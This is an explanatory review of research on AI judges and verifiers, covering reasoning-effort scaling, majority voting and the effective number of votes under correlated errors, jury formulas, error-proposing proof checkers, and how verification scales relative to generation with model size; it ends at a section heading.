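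Many newer models have an effort setting instead, which makes them reason for longer without cutting them off. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used this setting to test judges on olympiad proofs. Each judge saw a reference solution and scored a proof, and Grayzel measured how often the judge's pass-or-fail verdict matched a human expert's.

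Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and about 10,400 at its high setting. It agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both settings, while the cost of grading them roughly quadrupled, from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, five to match the experts' and five to differ from them. With only 200 proofs, the comparison could have missed a true gain of two or three percentage points.

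GPT-OSS 120B improved from 72% agreement at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at its highest setting. Repeated runs of this judge at high effort varied by only a few points, so the 12-point gain is too large to be noise. Grayzel concludes that the benefit of more effort depends on the model, since it was large for GPT-OSS and negligible for Gemini.

The two tests may also have covered different parts of a similar curve of accuracy against reasoning length. Gemini was already writing thousands of tokens at its lower setting, and Grayzel did not test it with minimal reasoning. GPT-OSS started with almost no reasoning, so the last few thousand tokens might have improved its accuracy as little as they improved Gemini's. GPT-OSS's 72% also came from a different sample of 200 proofs, on which a judge that marked every proof as wrong would have scored 68.5%.

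*PlaylistEval*, a test of models that judge video, has enough effort settings to show such a curve for one judge. *PlaylistEval* (2026) reports these results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

| Effort | Output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 364 | 51.7% |
| Low | 1,035 | 59.2% |
| Medium | 1,447 | 59.5% |
| High | 1,948 | 59.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first increase. At the highest setting, the judge was still much less accurate than humans. Its main difficulty was finding the relevant evidence in the video, and longer reasoning does not help if the judge has missed that evidence.

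Extra reasoning effort also has little effect on accuracy when the judge has an answer key. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models the correct answers to 600 very difficult questions and asked them whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and raising effort from low to medium changed accuracy by 0.1 points. A judge that has the correct answer mostly has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing.

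Most of the labels in that experiment came from agreement among the judges themselves. If only a few careful judges had noticed a real mistake, the study would have counted them as wrong. The researchers labeled the 47 most disputed items by hand. On those items, the effort setting changed 13.5% of the verdicts but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. As with Gemini's proof grading, the verdicts that got better and those that got worse almost canceled out.

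### Training a verifier to reason for longer

The largest gain associated with longer reasoning comes from Heimdall, a verifier that Shi and Jin built at ByteDance. They had another model write 16 solutions to each of many competition problems, then trained a reasoning model to judge the solutions one at a time, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. During training, Heimdall's accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its responses became much longer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 80.9% on the same solutions.

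Shi and Jin describe this as a test-time scaling law, but they do not fit a formula, and the model's parameters were changing along with response length. Early in training, accuracy rose quickly while response length fluctuated, and Heimdall passed o1-mini within 20 training steps. Length grew steadily later, when accuracy was approaching its final level and the model was learning to handle the hardest cases. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would need to test the finished verifier at several length limits.

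Shi and Jin also removed training problems for which every solution was correct or every solution was wrong, since a verifier can earn the reward on these just by recognizing how hard the problem is. When they left these problems in, Heimdall was less accurate, and the gap widened as training went on.

Running the trained Heimdall verifier repeatedly and taking a majority vote raised accuracy further. With up to 64 verdicts per solution, accuracy leveled off at about 97.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.0% on the 2025 AIME. The remaining errors were ones Heimdall made consistently. Some of its failures on the 2025 problems involved spatial reasoning, which its starting model was also poor at, so longer reasoning did not make up for that weakness.

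The 2025 problems are the fairer test, because Shi and Jin used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the model to keep. In a small test, Heimdall also judged nine of ten olympiad proofs correctly and found the flaws in seven of the eight bad ones, although it was trained only on problems with a final answer.

### When the procedure matters more than the length

Some errors are omissions, which leave the judge no incorrect text to inspect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that AI systems write from recorded medical consultations. They removed one fact from each complete note, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. The judge read the transcript and scored both versions. The measure is the share of pairs in which the incomplete note got the lower score, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

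Eight simple judge designs scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, but between 0.79 and 0.94 when the researchers added or altered a statement. With an omission, the note contains no false statement for the judge to check against the transcript.

Fox and colleagues then gave several prompts a reasoning budget of up to 12,000 tokens. The table shows the results on 131 omissions.

| Method | No reasoning | High reasoning |
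|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Plain prompt with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Detailed prompt written by hand, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check each one | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on every fact | 0.786 | – |

Reasoning clearly helped the plain prompt, which also reached 0.641 at medium effort. But the best method used no reasoning budget. In that method, a model first lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, so it answers many specific questions instead of one vague question about what might be missing.

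Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. A judge that had a similar list and a high reasoning budget, but gave the note a single score, reached 0.699. It cost about three times as much per note as the fact-by-fact check.

How much reasoning helped depended heavily on the prompt. Reasoning raised the score by 0.013 with the detailed prompt written by hand, which is within the noise, and by 0.123 with the prompt that told the judge to list and check the facts. An automatic search had produced the second prompt while the judge had no reasoning budget. Without one, the judge had no room to follow the instructions, and the prompt scored slightly worse than the plain one.

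The researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from the transcripts, which could favor a judge that works the same way. Fox and colleagues respond that a separate fact-checking method, with different prompts and its own list of facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician also sided with a version of the fact-by-fact method on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best single-score judge. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, and the review covered only notes where the two methods disagreed.

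On the full benchmark, a version of the fact-by-fact method scored 0.795 on omissions but only 0.661 on added or altered statements, where the best ordinary judge scored 0.939. It also did not score best on every measure of omissions. In practice, a judge sees one note without a complete version for comparison. Under those conditions, the prompt that lists and checks facts, with its reasoning budget, flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones. The fact-by-fact version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively, and also identified the missing fact.

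### Is there a scaling law for reasoning tokens?

None of these studies fits a formula that predicts a judge's accuracy from the number of reasoning tokens. They provide separate curves for particular models and tasks, often with only two points. Under a log-linear law, the gain per doubling of tokens would be constant, but these results give very different values for it:

| Study | Judge | Change in tokens | Points gained per doubling |
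|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 19.1 times | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 6.3 times | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 6.4 times | 2.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 8B (two models) | 4.1 times | 6.2 |
| *PlaylistEval* | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, minimal to low | 2.8 times | 5.0 |
| *PlaylistEval* | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, low to high | 1.9 times | 0.5 |
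| Grayzel | Gemini 3.1 Pro, default to high | 4.3 times | 0.0 |

The three Qwen3 models have similar results, but they come from one family and were evaluated on the same tests. The video judge's accuracy gain per doubling of tokens fell to about a tenth of its earlier value within a range of less than 2,000 tokens, so a straight line through its first two settings would have badly overestimated its accuracy at the last. A curve that levels off would fit better, but four points are too few to estimate its ceiling, and any estimate would apply only to that judge and task.

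Effort settings make it harder to combine results across models, because "high" does not mean the same amount of reasoning in each. Laddha and colleagues avoided this by setting token limits, but they also gave the judge different instructions in the short and long conditions. In the short condition, they told it to look only at the final answer.

Researchers also can't derive a usable scaling law by plotting accuracy against the number of tokens a judge chooses to write. If a judge writes more about harder questions, its longest replies may be its least accurate even when the extra reasoning helps. Researchers would need to have the same judge answer the same questions at many different lengths.

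## Does repeating a judgment or adding judges raise accuracy?

Repeating a judgment usually raises accuracy by no more than a few percentage points, mostly from the first few votes. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run or from judge to judge, but language models make many of the same errors every time. Larger gains come from methods that make the judgments differ from one another, keep more information from each one, or ask the judge an easier question.

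### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose a judge is right with probability p and its runs err independently. A user runs it k times, where k is odd, and takes the more common verdict. There are C(k, j) ways to choose which j verdicts are right, and each has probability p^j·(1 − p)^(k−j). The majority is right when more than half of the verdicts are, so

P(majority is right) = Σ C(k, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(k−j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

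With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three votes, 84% with five and 90% with nine. Its accuracy approaches 100% as k grows. If p is below 0.5, accuracy approaches zero instead, so voting makes a judge worse on any question it usually gets wrong.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every item, which is rarely true. The table compares two hypothetical judges with the same average accuracy. The first is right 74% of the time on every item. The second is right 90% of the time on 80% of the items and 10% of the time on the other 20%.

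| Votes | Same accuracy on every item | Accuracy differs between items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 79.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80.0% |

A single run per item cannot tell these judges apart. To predict what voting will do, a user needs several runs on each item.

Peng, Qi and colleagues collected such data in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). Each item in their benchmark contains an AI agent's work, one criterion, and a human label for whether the work meets it. The agents wrote research reports averaging 7,100 tokens or completed programming tasks whose full records average 49,400 tokens.

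The researchers ran GPT-OSS 120B nine times on each programming item in a sample of the benchmark. It was right in more than half of its runs on 80.2% of the items, and on these a seven-vote majority was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a three-vote majority 6.5% and a seven-vote majority 2.4%. These figures are close to those of the second imaginary judge. A nine-vote majority was never right on the second group, by definition, because the group contains only items that the model got wrong in most of its nine runs.

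This judge's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but was 3.6 points below its single-vote score with nine. The score is balanced accuracy, which weights passes and failures equally, and only 17% of the programming labels are failures. A few failures that the judge usually overlooks could therefore account for much of the drop.

With nine votes, the other five judges all improved on programming tasks, by between 0.6 and 4.0 points. Most had made more than half of their gain by the third vote. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. Heimdall's accuracy also leveled off under repeated voting, again because its remaining errors were consistent.

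### How many votes is a panel worth?

A panel of different judges should do better than one judge repeated, provided that they err on different items. The *error correlation*, r, measures how strongly two judges tend to err on the same items. To calculate it, researchers mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then take the ordinary correlation between the two judges' marks. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, both will be wrong on 9% of items if their errors are independent, and on 18% if r = 0.44.

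Correlation makes the average of several votes less reliable. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The average of k votes with correlation r between each pair has variance v·(1 + (k − 1)·r)/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)·r).

For nine judges with r = 0.44, this is 9/4.52, or 1.99. Adding more judges helps little, because this value can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.3 here.

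The formula also applies to repeated runs of one judge. When accuracy differs between items, the runs tend to fail on the same items, so their errors are correlated. For the second imaginary judge, the correlation r is 0.53, and nine runs count as much as 1.7 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors were among nine judges from seven model families, using four tests of 1,000 items each. Three tests use natural language inference, in which the judge decides how two pieces of text are related, and the label for each item is the most common answer among 100 people. The fourth is RewardBench. The last column shows what a majority vote would score if the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently.

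| Test | r | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored lower than its best member on three tests and only 0.2 points higher on the fourth. On MNLI, dropping a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. A panel may still be useful to someone without labeled data, who may not know which judge is best. But agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

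Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli also tried replacing the majority vote with methods that estimate each judge's reliability. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

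Some of the measured correlation may come from wrong labels. Suppose two judges are each truly right 95% of the time and err independently, but 3% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabeled items, which produces an apparent correlation of 0.33. The inference tests are especially prone to this because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine.

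Newer and stronger judges may also share fewer errors. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming tasks. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all items that either judge got wrong, the correlation between two judges' errors is roughly 0.2 to 0.25. Three such judges would then be worth about two independent votes, and adding more judges would never raise that above four or five. By contrast, the best jury of small judges in *SLMJURY* gained almost nothing from voting.

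### A formula for juries that solve the problem

The models on a panel can also solve the problem themselves instead of judging answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), several models each solve the problem without seeing the generator's answers, and the user keeps the candidate answer that the most models also reached.

Voting on a numerical answer has an advantage over voting on a verdict. When the only choices are "correct" and "incorrect", all the jurors who are wrong vote the same way, but with a number they may give different wrong answers, so the correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes.

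Liu turns this into a formula with three inputs: the jurors' average accuracy a, their error correlation r, and the shared-misconception rate s. The last is the probability that a juror who is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. The model works as follows:

1. Each problem has its own probability p that a juror solves it. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean a, and a higher r puts more of them near 0 or 1.
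2. Each of the M jurors solves the problem with probability p.
3. A juror who fails gives the common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no one else gives.
4. The answer with the most votes wins, and a tie counts as a win for the correct answer.

The jury's accuracy is therefore

Σ P(c jurors are right)·P(at most c of the others give the common wrong answer), summed over c from 1 to M.

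Take three jurors with a = 0.7 and r = 0.5. The formula gives a 54% chance that all three are right, 18% that two are, 14% that one is and 15% that none is. If there is only one possible wrong answer, s is 1 and the jury needs at least two correct votes, so its accuracy is 71%, barely above a single juror's 70%. If wrong answers never match, s is 0 and the formula gives 85%, but that counts every three-way tie as a win. Breaking those ties at random would give 76%.

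Liu tested the formula with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The predictions used a more detailed version of s, with separate rates for up to six common wrong answers, and differed from the jury's actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The average error was 2.4 points when the wrong-answer rates came from the other six benchmarks. For a second panel with newer models, the average error was 3.6 points over six benchmarks.

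This is a better predictive test than most fitted curves in this field have had, but the accuracy and error correlation still came from labeled answers to the same problems. Average accuracy alone also probably explains much of the difference between an easy benchmark and a hard one. All seven predictions in the main test were too high. The largest miss was on the 2025 AIME, where the formula predicted 53.1% and the jury scored 43.3%. That miss could be chance, since the test has only 30 problems, but counting ties as wins would also push the predictions up.

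The formula also predicts how often all the jurors will agree on the same wrong answer, which no vote can correct. The four models did this on 3.0% of GPQA problems and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro problems, close to the predicted 3.0% and 15.5%. In one GPQA chemistry problem, all four gave a compound's enthalpy of formation per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Two of the six unanimous errors on GPQA were correct answers that the grading program failed to recognize.

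Errors were less correlated in juries of different models than in repeated samples from one model. The average correlation was 0.68 within one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. By the effective-votes formula, four votes equal about 1.3 independent votes if they come from one model, 1.6 if they come from different models in one family and 1.7 if they come from different families. Using different families therefore adds little over using different models from one family. When Liu held the jurors' average accuracy constant, mixed juries beat repeated samples by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 2024 AIME, which also has only 30 problems. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

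A jury can still be useful for choosing among answers. Given 12 candidate solutions to each of 674 olympiad problems, the jury chose correctly 72.6% of the time. The most common answer was right 65.4% of the time, and a single model that scored each solution chose correctly 62.2% of the time. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 79.1%. The jury adds three models besides the one that generated the solutions, so part of its advantage may come from those models' own ability to solve the problems.

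### Varying the criteria and filtering the judgments

Repeated judgments are more useful when they are based on different criteria. DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, starts each judgment by writing its own principles for the request. It then critiques the answers by those principles and scores each one from 1 to 10. Sampling the model again produces new principles and critiques. The user shuffles the answers before each judgment and adds up each answer's scores, so 32 judgments give a total between 32 and 320, with far fewer ties.

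The researchers also trained a meta reward model to predict whether a judgment is correct. It scores all the judgments, and only the higher-scoring half count towards the total. The table shows average scores on a group of reward-model benchmarks. The plain judge and DeepSeek-GRM both started from Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model.

| Judgments | Plain judge | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
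| 1 | 67.0 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | – | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Without the filter, DeepSeek-GRM gained about 0.9 points each time the number of judgments doubled, up to eight, and 0.2 points per doubling after that. A version trained to judge without writing principles scored 68.0 with eight judgments, so the principles seem to matter. A semi-scalar model gained only 0.3 points from eight judgments, because its numerical scores hardly changed even when its critiques did.

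These gains are partly due to the baseline, a single sampled judgment, which the randomness of sampling makes less accurate. When DeepSeek-GRM always chose its most likely next token, it scored 69.9 with one judgment. Compared with that score, 32 sampled judgments added only 1.1 points without the filter and 2.9 with it.

Filtering the judgments helps more than voting over them. Keeping only the judgment that the second model rated highest out of 32 gave a score of 71.5, higher than adding up all 32. This method is closer to best-of-N selection than to a majority vote, and it depends on having a good second model.

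Voting barely improved judgments of correctness. On the correctness part of the PPE benchmark, 32 votes raised the score from 59.8 to 60.4, and the filter brought it to 63.2. A scalar reward model trained from the same starting model scored 66.7 with a single pass.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

A judge that gives whole-number scores discards information. Suppose it puts a 60% probability on a score of 5 and 40% on a score of 4 for one answer. For another answer, it puts 90% on a 5 and 10% on a 4. Both answers get a 5, although the judge is more confident in the second. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.6 and 4.9.

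Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, build on this idea. Their score is

R = average over criteria and repetitions of Σ P(score token)·(value of that token).

The judge sees two attempts at a task and scores both on a 20-level scale. The researchers tested it on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. The measure is pairwise accuracy, or how often a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, they varied three things:

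| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens used, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repetitions, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from one to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs show any errors. Scoring them separately seems to help. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria for a programming task into one prompt, every judge did worse, often by more than ten points.

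In one task, finer scores helped a judge tell a successful attempt from a failed one. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, it compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. In the failed one, it tested the new query against a modified copy. Over 100 repeated judgments with whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the successful attempt won 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, it won 69 times and lost 31. With 20 levels, it won 77 times and lost 23. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have produced about 56 wins in total, so the expected scores added information here.

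On the whole benchmark, however, much of the apparent gain may come from counting ties as errors. GPT-5.5's token probabilities are not available, so Kwok and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, from which Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced the expected score. The table compares this method with GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. The fourth column counts half of the ties as correct, as random tie-breaking would on average.

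| Judgments | Whole-number scores | Ties | Whole-number scores, ties broken at random | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Expected scores lose their advantage when ties are broken at random. With either method, using 16 judgments instead of one still raises accuracy, but only by about one point. The gain was larger on videos of robots, where the judge had to tell which of two attempts got further. With Qwen 3.6 35B, accuracy rose from 81.5% with one judgment to 87.4% with eight, then leveled off.

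The full method also improved agents' final results. GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt, and 86.5% when the Gemini judge chose among five attempts. A judge that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would have reached 92.1%.

### Proposing errors and checking each one

If a judge usually misses a mistake when it reads a whole proof, more votes on the proof won't help. But the judge may do better when someone points to the mistake and asks whether it is real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to screen proofs before human experts read them.

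Experts in this position want to lose very few valid proofs. The researchers therefore limit the share of valid proofs that the verifier rejects, for example to 5%, and then try to make the true negative rate as high as possible. Their method has four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and splits each part again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole proof.
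2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors, with the full proof still in view.
3. A validator looks at one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error received. The verifier rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

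The table compares the true negative rates with those from 16 votes on the whole proof, at a limit of 5% false rejections. *Hard2Verify* is the set of olympiad solutions described earlier, and *FirstProof-Eval* contains research-level problems.

| Model | Test | 16 votes on the proof | Proposing and checking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% |
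| GPT-OSS 120B | *FirstProof-Eval* | 35.9% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Putnam competition | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | *Hard2Verify* | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | *FirstProof-Eval* | 42.6% | 60.0% |

Suppose one proof in 20 is valid, the verifier keeps 95% of the valid ones, and an expert reads every proof it keeps. Raising the true negative rate from 38.4% to 70.4% cuts the number of proofs the expert reads for each valid one from 13.3 to 6.9.

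More compute alone does not explain the gain. When Nie and colleagues took up to 64 votes on whole proofs with GPT-OSS 120B, the true negative rate leveled off at every limit on false rejections. Their method also did better than voting at every token budget they compared on *FirstProof-Eval*. The same model was much better at judging a specific proposed error than a whole proof. The probability that it ranked an invalid item above a valid one was 0.90 for proposed errors and 0.68 for whole proofs.

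Extra votes helped again when the question was narrower, especially under strict limits on false rejections. With no false rejections allowed on *FirstProof-Eval*, raising the number of votes per proposed error from 10 to 30 increased the true negative rate from 38.7% to 56.5% for GPT-OSS 120B and from 13.6% to 52.3% for GPT-5 mini. With a 10% limit on false rejections, a few votes were generally enough. Splitting the proof more finely also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of splitting.

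The researchers chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for the test, so results on new proofs could be worse. Also, the Putnam test's valid proofs are official solutions and its invalid ones come from language models, so a verifier could score well partly by recognizing which proofs a model wrote. This matters most for a version of the validator that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning. With no false rejections allowed, training raised the true negative rate from 0% to 85.8% on the Putnam test but only from 50.4% to 57.8% on *FirstProof-Eval*. It brought no improvement on *Hard2Verify*, where models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions.

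With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers examined, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

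## Do verifiers improve faster or slower than generators as models grow?

In some experiments, adding parameters improves generators more than verifiers, and in others it improves verifiers more. Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures, because a generator's win rate, a verifier's accuracy and the gain from filtering answers can move in different directions. The evidence is clearer on factual questions, where verification improves first and generation then catches up.

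### Two gains per doubling

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) measured how both generators and verifiers improve with size. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to search the web and answer questions from Reddit. They also trained reward models to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Doubling the generator's parameters raised the average score of its answers by about 0.09 points, and doubling the reward model's parameters raised its accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points.

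The policy's score is already in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.09 means about 52%. If the reward model's accuracy starts at 70%, its log-odds are log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847. At 70.4% they are 0.866, a gain of 0.019. In log-odds, the policy therefore gained nearly five times as much per doubling as the reward model did.

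The largest model is almost eight doublings bigger than the smallest. At these rates, the largest policy would beat the smallest in about 67% of comparisons, while the reward model would gain about 3 points of accuracy. The reward model's rate is close to the half a point per doubling that Anthropic's researchers found the following year.

The comparison is rough, partly because wrong labels shrink the reward model's measured gain more than the policy's. If a fifth of the human labels are wrong at random, a reward model that scores 70% is actually right 83.3% of the time, and a rise to 70.4% is a rise to 84.0%, or 0.049 in log-odds. Under the same assumption, the policy's win rate of 52.2% becomes 53.7%, or 0.150 in log-odds. The policy's gain is then about three times the reward model's, down from nearly five times.

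The scale also compares two different events, a policy beating a smaller version of itself and a reward model agreeing with a person, so equal gains on the scale need not mean equal improvement. A separate 175B reward model scored the policies because human ratings were expensive. The trends with parameter count were also noisy.

The amount of training data affects this comparison more than any of the factors above. Doubling the number of human demonstrations raised the policy's score by 0.13. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.8 points, or about 0.087 in log-odds from the same starting accuracy. The policy's gain was then only 1.5 times the reward model's. The reward models seem to have been limited more by too few comparisons than by too few parameters.

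### Growing one model at a time

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) compared the two another way, by pairing a large generator with a small verifier and then a small generator with a large verifier. They used GPT-3 models on grade-school word problems, with the verifier choosing among many solutions. The large generator with the small verifier did significantly better. They suggest that a verifier often does little thorough checking and relies instead on coarse cues that separate a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, which a small model can learn.

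Two years later, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, got the opposite result on the same problems. They trained small generators on 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions written as Python programs, then trained verifiers to choose among 48 attempts. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Generator | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier | Gain from the largest verifier over the smallest |
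|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 | 7.2 |
| 350M | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 | 10.4 |
| 1.3B | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 9.8 |

Going from the smallest verifier to the largest added 9.1 points on average, compared with 6.4 for generators. Liu and colleagues note that this goes against the intuition that verification is easier than generation. If it were easier, a small verifier should have been enough.

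The results probably conflict because the small generators differed in how good they already were. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on about 7,500 problems, and the 6B model solved only about 21% of the test problems in one attempt. The 125M generator in *TinyGSM* solved 63%, and the 1.3B generator had at least one correct solution among 32 attempts for 94% of the problems. A better generator helps more when correct solutions are scarce, but once they are plentiful, the verifier's ability to find them limits the result. These experiments therefore show whether the generator or the verifier was the weaker part of a particular pair, not which one improves faster as models grow.

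The advantage of a bigger verifier was also less consistent on SVAMP, a set of altered word problems the models had not trained on. With the 1.3B verifier, the 350M generator scored 79.0% and the 1.3B generator scored 75.6%.

### Learning to judge and learning to imitate

A generator can also serve as a verifier without further training, because it assigns a probability to every answer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) compares this approach with a trained preference model of the same size. The researchers trained a generator to imitate good answers and ranked new answers by the average log-probability it gave their tokens. They trained the preference model, which outputs a scalar reward, on pairs of better and worse answers.

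The preference models improved much faster with size on tasks where answers vary in quality, such as summarizing articles or picking the most sensible ending to a story. On most tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two approaches did about equally well.

The largest of these experiments used about 500,000 Python functions with automatic tests. The researchers had models of up to 13 billion parameters write eight versions of each function, then trained preference models on pairs of working and failing versions. They used both the preference models and the imitation models to rank 100 new attempts at each function in a test set. The preference models were only slightly better at ranking a working version first.

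This seems to conflict with the large gain that Cobbe and colleagues got from trained verifiers. The Anthropic researchers suggest that their imitation models were a much stronger baseline because they had already been trained on a lot of Python, while Cobbe and colleagues had thousands of times less data. If so, a verifier's advantage on correctness tasks partly reflects how little its generator has learned, and it may shrink as the generator trains on more of the same kind of data. None of these models wrote out reasoning before ranking, so the result may not hold for modern judges.

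### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap combines both abilities in one number. An early version appears in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which tests models of up to 52 billion parameters on their own answers. Each model estimated the probability that each of its answers was true. The researchers then compared the model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those it rated more than 50% likely to be true. The difference grew with model size, which they took as a sign that self-evaluation was improving relative to generation.

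Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define two versions of this measure. A verifier scores many answers to each problem, and the user keeps those with high enough scores. Then

absolute gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers, and

relative gap = (accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers)/(1 − accuracy of all answers), calculated for each problem and then averaged.

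The relative version allows for the fact that a generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point. But both versions also change when only the generator improves. If a generator is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts a share T of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones, then

accuracy of the kept answers = a·T/(a·T + (1 − a)·F).

The table applies this to an imaginary verifier that always accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, with every problem equally hard:

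| Generator's accuracy | After filtering | Absolute gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 | 23% |
| 30% | 63.2% | 33.2 | 47% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 30.0 | 60% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 | 71% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 | 74% |

The absolute gap rises and then falls, and the relative gap keeps rising, although the verifier never changes. Only the effect on the odds is constant. In every row, filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by T/F, which is 4. So the growing difference in the 2022 study does not by itself show that self-evaluation was improving faster than generation. A model that goes from weak to moderately good would show the same growth even if its ability to check itself stayed fixed.

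### What *Mind the Gap* found

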